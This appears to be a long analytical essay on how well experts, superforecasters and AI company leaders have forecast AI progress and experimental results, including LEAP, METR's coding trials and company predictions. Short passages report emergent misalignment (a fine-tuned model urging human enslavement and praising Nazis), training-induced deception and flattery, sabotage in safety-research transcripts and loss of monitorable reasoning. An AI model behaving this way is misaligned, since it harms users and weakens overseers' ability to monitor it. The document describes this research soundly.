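Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, collected forecasts from readers of his website and later found that most were overconfident. Anyone relying on such forecasts can correct for overconfidence by planning for a wider range of dates. Moving the whole range earlier corrects a different error, which is expecting progress to be too slow.

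### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious attempt to track experts' forecasts of AI is FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has run since June 2025. About once a month, the same people answer five or six questions with written resolution criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's make-up and first results.

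The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median superforecaster spent 90. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

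Only 20 of these experts, or 6% of the expert panel, worked at leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Staff of the top AI labs, a slightly different list, made up 18% of the people FRI invited but 8% of those who answered, so they were roughly 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. FRI gives their answers extra weight to make up for this, which barely changes the main results. But weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the lab staff who answered and those who didn't.

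AI company employees on this panel showed little sign of expecting faster progress than the other experts, though people often assume they do. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of expert groups 408 times, on questions where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more AI progress. Only 32 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance. However, most of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies, so this result shows little about people who can see unreleased models. The 20 who worked at those companies are too few to say much about separately. If half of them held some view, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

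The heads of leading AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) expert panel expected it later. FRI initially misdescribed one figure it used to show this. It reported that, given scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. The question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030, so an answer of 23% could come from someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it or from someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. FRI revised its wording after readers pointed this out.

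The experts also disagreed widely. Across the questions that asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The standard deviation of the whole panel's views was therefore about 1.4 times what a typical expert's own uncertainty would suggest (the square root of 1/0.49). Someone who consults only one expert should treat the answer as noticeably less certain than the expert does.

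### How the panel's forecasts are doing

Most of the panel's questions are still open, but some forecasts have already proved too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is also on the panel, compared several of them with events in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The table combines these comparisons with FRI's own updates.

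| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
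| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Experts' forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast that AI would score 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before then.

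The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only 15 hard problems, as a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. The leading models had each solved one of them, and the earlier models had solved three between them, before GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast was still far too low, as the post says, but a handful of problems made the difference.

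Scoring the panel this early also exaggerates how often it underestimated AI progress. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can turn out to be too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until the end of 2030. The early results therefore mostly come from questions on which AI moved fast. Still, several forecasts with deadlines in 2025 and 2026 were too low. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

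Todd gives two reasons for making the same mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect a constant gain in points will therefore underestimate progress in a benchmark's early years. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year reaches 32% after four years, while one that gains two points a year reaches only 10%.

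In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

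By then the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. FRI defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both conditional on its arrival by 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.

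Even these new forecasts went out of date quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could do 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

### The Millennium Prize question

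In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve one. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

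It happened within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

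AI researchers had expected this to take much longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, which Todd describes, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

These forecasts were partly about how the Clay Institute recognizes solutions, so a 10% forecast for something that happens is not necessarily as bad as it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) question depends on the Clay Institute reporting that a solution exists. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* recounts how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, looked up the Clay Institute's rules. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Mayland concluded that a "yes" by the end of 2027 was almost impossible,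 whatever AI could do, and put it at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Because of the two-year wait, the 2027 question will probably resolve as "no", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The 2030 question will probably resolve as "yes" if the solutions are published in time. The same forecasts get very different Brier scores depending on whether they are scored by FRI's rule or by whether AI has solved the problems.

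| | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by the end of 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| Score if the rule makes it a "no" | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Score if the 2026 solutions count | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Probability by the end of 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| Score if it is a "yes" | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Mayland looks best under the official rule because Mayland had read the rule. Reading that 2% as a belief about AI's mathematical ability would have been a serious mistake.

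One early event also can't settle whether a panel is calibrated, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, but it can shift a reader's opinion. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the panel is well calibrated and that it underestimates progress so much that events it gives 10% happen 40% of the time. The event is four times as likely in the second case, so the reader should now be 80% confident that the panel underestimates progress. If the experts privately put the chance of a solution at 20% and wrote 10% only because of the two-year wait, the event is only twice as likely in the second case, and the reader should be about 67% confident.

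If the Clay Institute accepts the 2026 solution, the 60% forecast for a solution by 2040 will score 0.16, which is fairly good. The experts were wrong mainly about timing, since they gave only a 20% chance of a solution before 2031. The FrontierMath result also suggests an error about timing, but it isn't independent evidence, because both results came from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability.

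The panel's most useful clue was an informal prediction by an insider. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might do it within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited the remark, while those who gave low ones mostly left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of the latter preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

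Hassabis's period ended around July 2026, about two months before OpenAI's solution. His prediction about DeepMind failed because OpenAI solved the problem first, but it was a much better sign of how close AI was than the panel's median. Mayland called how seriously to take Hassabis the biggest factor in the forecast, and ended up at twice the median for 2030. The prediction was unusually easy to use because it named a kind of result and a period, and because Hassabis had probably seen work in progress that the panel hadn't.

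### When AI would match the superforecasters

FRI runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026, FRI published the LEAP panel's predictions of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

By July, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. These results don't yet show that AI has beaten the superforecasters, because the margins of error overlap and the human forecasts are two years old. But all three forecast dates now look too late, and the superforecasters' date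 was the closest.

Straight-line extrapolation did better than any of the groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would close the 0.020 gap in 1.25 years. The institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

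Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to FRI's description of superforecasters as "the most bullish group". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that FRI's blog post left out a passage from the full report, which said that many respondents thought an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark has many data-heavy questions and tests so many systems that one might pass by luck. The complaint is fair, because someone can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think that AI forecasts worse in general.

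It doesn't make the superforecasters' date any more accurate, though, and some of Good Judgment's reassurance was out of date within months. The company wrote that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on the platform questions, but an AI system had overtaken them on those questions by July. The gap also narrowed in a separate contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the lead had been about 20 points.

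### How much knowing about AI helps

These results could mean expertise adds very little. Experts and superforecasters tied overall in the 2022 tournament, and the different kinds of expert on the LEAP panel mostly agree with each other. On 69% of the panel's questions about the pace of AI, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable. When both groups were wrong about AI, they were usually wrong in the same direction.

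Expertise might help more with forecasting AI than with forecasting world politics. Superforecasters built their records mostly on political questions, where they can often start from the rate of similar past events. For AI there may be no similar events, or only misleading ones, and people who know the technology may be quicker to recognize this.

The Millennium Prize forecasts give some support for this. Many panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Adding up the years each problem has been open, that is about one solution every 150 years. At that rate, the chance that somebody solves at least one of the remaining six is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' medians for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%. The match may be a coincidence, especially given the two-year wait, but for the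 first five years the experts forecast almost as if AI would change nothing.

The 2022 tournament supports it too, since the experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The main reason for doubt is the experts' optimism about climate technology. If experts generally expect more from new technology, they will look well informed whenever a technology advances quickly. To distinguish knowledge from optimism, we would need questions on which AI experts expected less progress than superforecasters and were right. LEAP has few questions on which the experts expect less. In one of them, experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in 25% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while superforecasters expect 45%, but the answer is 14 years away.

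Self-driving cars will provide an earlier test of the experts' optimism. The median expert expects them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expects 8%. Their share depends as much on regulation and manufacturing as on the technology, so if the experts' forecast is too high, this will suggest that they know what AI can do but not how fast people will adopt it.

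For now, it seems reasonable to give AI experts' forecasts slightly more weight than others' on what AI will be able to do, but no extra weight on its wider effects. The experts' advantage may be shrinking, since superforecasters revised their views more than experts did by 2026 and now expect faster progress on some measures. Superforecasters' predictions were also the closest on ForecastBench, though its subject is forecasting, in which they are arguably the experts.

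### How little of this concerns safety

The researcher with the half-built program wants to know whether models' reasoning will stay useful to monitors, and hardly any of these questions are about anything similar. The resolved questions in the 2022 tournament covered weapons, energy, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. LEAP's questions cover investment, capabilities, adoption and effects on society, and its first three surveys contained no question about whether people could read or monitor a model's reasoning.

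The closest questions concern dangerous abilities, such as those measured by the virology test, or how much AI research might speed up. In a 2025 survey, METR and FRI asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. No single benchmark could measure this directly, so the question relied on an imagined panel of experts who would judge how much more economically valuable one model was than another. A question about monitorability would need to be defined with similar care.

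Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are more common, but nobody can score them yet, and they change a lot. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier when the survey was repeated a year later. Differences in wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. So even a reader who trusts OpenAI's researchers as a group should be careful with a forecast from one of them, since a colleague might have given a different one.

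## Experiments in which researchers predicted results

Two colleagues with the same data may make different forecasts because they expect their company to make different decisions, or because they disagree about how models behave. In a defined experiment, forecasters know what the experimenters will do and how they will measure the outcome, so a wrong prediction can't be blamed on a change of plan. If insiders' technical understanding improves their forecasts, the improvement should be most visible in these experiments.

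### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test of this kind in AI safety comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, an early 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws undisclosed to the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. About 20% of its answers to a small set of selected questions were misaligned.

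Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Hiding the real results in a list was a good way to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the answer all along. But the researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities. Someone who would have given the result a 2% chance and someone who would have given it 25% could both call it surprising, though their Brier scores would be 0.96 and 0.56. The survey is good evidence that researchers did not expect the effect, but it doesn't show how low a probability they would have given it.

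The researchers who made the discovery weren't looking for it either. In *finding emergent misalignment*, one of them recalls that the insecure-code experiment was a low priority and that OpenAI's automatic check on training files nearly blocked it. The effect was very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. If the team had used only 2,000, they would probably have missed it, and an expert who predicted that nothing much would happen would have seemed right.

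*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also points out that the usual misalignment rate depends on which AI model judges the answers, the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned and which questions the researchers ask. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models trained on harmless but unusual tastes gave misaligned answers too, at a rate of 54 out of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) for one set of tastes and 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%) for another. An earlier team had found about 4% after training on explicitly misaligned code. A forecaster asked whether training on such tastes would make a model "broadly misaligned" would have needed to know whether a rate of 5% counted.

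### Later predictions about safety experiments

A much larger test followed in September 2026, with AI models as the forecasters. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a specific failure, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. The forecasting questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The researchers measured each failure with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation.

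Leading AI models did badly when asked directly. On a version of the test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Anthropic's Fable 5 got 51.0%, about the same as random guessing. Models asked to predict the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance, even though the model itself is the forecaster most likely to have inside access.

A more methodical forecaster did better. An AI read the dataset and scored how strongly and how broadly the data pushed a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those scores with how often the failure being predicted had emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the untrained model was to it. This method got 69.7% right, with a Brier score of 0.134 on the full test set. Failures emerged in about 22% of those cases, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), which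 is worse, but not by much.

Chen and colleagues also found that the dataset affected the outcomes more than the model or the kind of failure did. This is encouraging for insiders, because staff often know what data their company trains on and outsiders mostly don't. But the AI models that failed to predict the outcomes had seen 100 examples from each dataset, so access to the data was evidently not enough without a good way of using it.

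That comparison included no human forecasts. For each of six safety experiments in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the person running the experiment, predicted the main results and were often wrong.

### METR's coding trial

The most thorough comparison of forecasts with an experimental result concerns productivity rather than safety. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025 to test whether AI tools helped experienced programmers work faster. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code.

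Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers listed the tasks before the draw, they could not choose easier ones for the AI group. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of the time.

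METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. The 34 economics experts were mainly academics and PhD students. The 54 machine-learning experts included academics and staff of frontier AI companies, but the paper gives only one average for the whole group. METR told the experts about the study's design and the software projects, and paid them more for accurate forecasts.

Every group expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it and the machine-learning experts' forecasts implied 62, compared with an actual 119. One of the trial's authors had doubted that it was worth running, because a large speed-up seemed obvious.

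After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used the tools for many hours without learning whether the tools helped, probably because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without them. This is a reason to be cautious about AI company staff's estimates of their own speed-up from AI.

The developers' forecasts were still somewhat informative. The correlation between how long they expected tasks to take and how long the tasks took was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could also tell, to some extent, where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings (a third or more), and it slowed them down most where they forecast the smallest savings. A reader could reasonably have used their forecasts to decide which tasks to give to AI, but not to decide whether AI was worth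 using, because the forecasts were wrong about the overall level of savings.

The experts may have started from the wrong base rate. Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped programmers, and two that used more artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. A forecast of 38% was sensible for an average programming experiment. But these developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had high standards that AI-written code often didn't meet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The experts knew about the setting but apparently didn't adjust their forecasts enough for it.

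This result does not show that AI tools slowed programmers in general in 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been tiny, and Becker and colleagues warned that results might differ for small new projects or unfamiliar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

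### What happened as the tools improved

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results pointed the other way.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Forecast by developers | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
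| Measured in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in late 2025, ten original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically distinguishable from no effect, and METR (2026) called them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. METR thought AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, by more than the raw figures suggest.

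The developers seem to have been right about where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median answer was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between participants' beliefs and the measured results in the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public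 results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Another method is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of work as the others did in eight. This method avoids losing people who refuse to work without AI, but it can only compare one model with another. Measurement is no easier inside an AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had accelerated about twofold by October 2026, but that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

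The original developers' forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong for the trial they took part in, but it is well within the range that METR measured for ten of them less than a year later. People who judge AI's usefulness by its apparent capabilities may often make estimates that are wrong at the time but become roughly right soon afterwards.

### Which of two research ideas works better

METR's experts were all predicting one number, so if they shared a wrong assumption, all their predictions would be wrong. Researchers can show more of what they know by answering many separate questions.

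In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Each question described two competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and the researchers predicted which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers worked on each of five topics, including alignment, and 68% had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each answer.

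The majority of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had some ability, but not much.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic, and these five together scored 60.0%. Selecting the top scorers would probably give a result this high even if no researcher were good at the task. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%. The researchers' answers were slightly less independent than coin tosses, which lowers that figure somewhat. Each researcher agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five coin-tossers.

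Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, only seven more pairs than the experts. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which included other fields such as computer vision and robotics, it got 77% right. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. The system also got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen.

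So the descriptions contained clues about which idea would win, and the experts mostly missed them. One likely reason is that the experts had had less feedback. The system learned from thousands of answers, while a researcher might run a few dozen experiments a year and rarely write down a prediction first. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who in their own work could discuss an idea for a week or try a small version of it. But an informal prediction in an interview probably gets less than nine minutes' thought.

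### Averages, seniority and specialism

Economists and psychologists have collected forecasts of experiments for longer than AI researchers have, and they have found more skill among forecasters. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at the dull task of alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes under 15 different incentives. Some incentives were payments and others were psychological, such as telling people how well others had done. The experts first saw the results for three other conditions as a starting point.

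The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of individual experts. Being a full professor, having many citations, working in the relevant field or knowing the experimental setting made no measurable difference to accuracy. Experts predicted the amount of effort more accurately than non-experts, but non-experts were just as good at ranking the incentives from least to most effective.

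If the same is true in AI, an insider's seniority is not a reason to trust their predictions about how models will behave. A chief scientist's forecast might still deserve more weight than a junior researcher's because the chief scientist has access to the company's plans.

Averaging helped because different experts made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. METR's 54 machine-learning experts were wrong by 57 percentage points on average, and adding 500 similar experts would probably have changed the answer little. The problem in Wen and colleagues' study was that the researchers had hardly any knowledge to combine.

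*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Anna Dreber and colleagues, 2015) describes a market in which researchers bet on a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. They traded contracts that paid out if a particular result replicated, meaning it held up when the experiment was repeated. The price of a contract serves as the group's probability that the result would replicate. Prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 studies, or 71%. Only 16 of the 41 replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 61%.

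Members of the public did far worse on studies from the same project. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), participants' average forecast was above 50% for all 89 studies, but only 36 replicated. Their forecasts were therefore right 40% of the time, even though they were averaged across many people. Knowing the field helped here, perhaps mainly because researchers knew how often published results fail to replicate.

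Trading may add little accuracy over a survey. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. Market prices were right 73% of the time and correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, while the average of participants' survey answers correlated at 0.56.

Psychologists who predict replications have an original result to judge and know roughly how often such results hold up, an advantage AI researchers usually lack. When Betley and colleagues ran their survey, no record existed of how often narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues have since begun to build one, and their best forecaster relied on it.

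### How surprising results distort the record

Researchers are more likely to report experts' predictions when the result surprised the experts, and readers are more likely to remember those cases. Suppose experts correctly predict the results of 80 out of 100 experiments. If research teams publish the predictions for 10% of the experiments that experts got right and 50% of those they got wrong, readers will see eight correct predictions and ten incorrect ones, and the experts will seem to be wrong more often than right.

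The emergent misalignment survey is the most exposed to this problem, because the team already knew it had a striking result. METR collected its forecasts before it knew the outcome, but a trial in which AI had saved 38% of the developers' time would have been much less famous. The replication markets and Wen and colleagues' test are less exposed, since both scored a whole set of questions regardless of the answers.

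AI researchers sometimes predict an unsurprising result correctly. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 12 of its coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a paper that the researchers behind the original work would accept. Seven said 30% or less, four said between 40% and 60%, and one said 95%. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Taking the middle of each range, the average forecast was about 36%, which gives a Brier score of 0.13. That score is respectable, but it rests on only two papers, and nobody outside the project would have heard much about the result.

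Some error is also unavoidable, however expert the forecaster, because the same piece of work can get a different score when it is trained and tested again. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, allows for this variation.

### From an experiment to a date

Predicting an experiment's result means predicting what will happen if someone takes a given action. To forecast that models' reasoning will be unreadable in about a year, a forecaster also has to predict whether and when a company will take an action that makes it unreadable, and whether anyone will fix the problem.

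Suppose an OpenAI researcher is 80% sure that a large increase in reinforcement learning would make a model's reasoning unreadable. They think there is a 60% chance that the company will train a model this way within a year, and a 50% chance that, if the reasoning becomes unreadable, it will release the model without fixing it. The chance of OpenAI releasing a model with unreadable reasoning is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. If the researcher understood the models well enough to be certain that the training would have this effect, the forecast would rise to only 30%. If they were still 80% sure of the effect but knew that the company had already decided on the training, it would rise to 40%.

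Mistakes about the experiment can also matter less over a longer period. METR's machine-learning experts were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but anyone who used their forecast to plan for programmers relying heavily on AI by 2026 would have done well. A forecast with a deadline is still wrong, though, if the predicted result comes a year late.

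## AI companies' forecasts about their own models

An AI company's leaders, unlike the experts in METR's trial, who were predicting other people's results, can partly decide whether their forecasts come true. They choose what their teams build and can tell staff to use it. That influence ought to make their forecasts unusually accurate, and a few are specific enough to check.

### A ledger of public forecasts

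The list below covers public forecasts of AI capabilities by AI companies or their leaders, with deadlines no later than early 2027. It is not a random sample, because it includes only forecasts famous enough for journalists and bloggers to record the wording, and they rarely do that for a cautious forecast by a junior engineer. The share of misses is therefore a poor guide to how often company forecasts fail.

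| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind: "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps in "a year or year and a half" | About July 2026 | Missed. OpenAI solved the problem in September |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Probably missed, even at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "may be" writing "essentially all" code | March 2026 | Roughly right at Anthropic, doubtful elsewhere |
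| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an AI that can do a research intern's job | September 2026 | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Amodei: AI may handle most or all of software engineering within six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |

The forecasts about code are the best documented. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes both remarks.

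Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code that anyone produces. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assumed he meant Anthropic's own code, which it considered a charitable reading, and concluded in October 2025 that the forecast had probably failed even there. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that this reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine programming than at one that builds something new.

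Anthropic's own figure did rise quickly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool, Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). By June, Anthropic's leadership put the share at more than 90%, including scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder. The company therefore passed 90% between seven and 15 months after Amodei spoke. If we read the forecast as about Anthropic, that is probably about twice as long as he expected, and the vaguer 12-month forecast did better than the confident one.

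Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error of a year or two is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

Hassabis correctly forecast how close AI was in mathematics, but not which company would get there. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI also covers mathematics, but is much broader. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company telling the White House's science office that it expected systems with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes this look much less extravagant than it did in 2025,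 but mathematics is only one discipline, and the deadline of early 2027 is a few months away.

### The research intern

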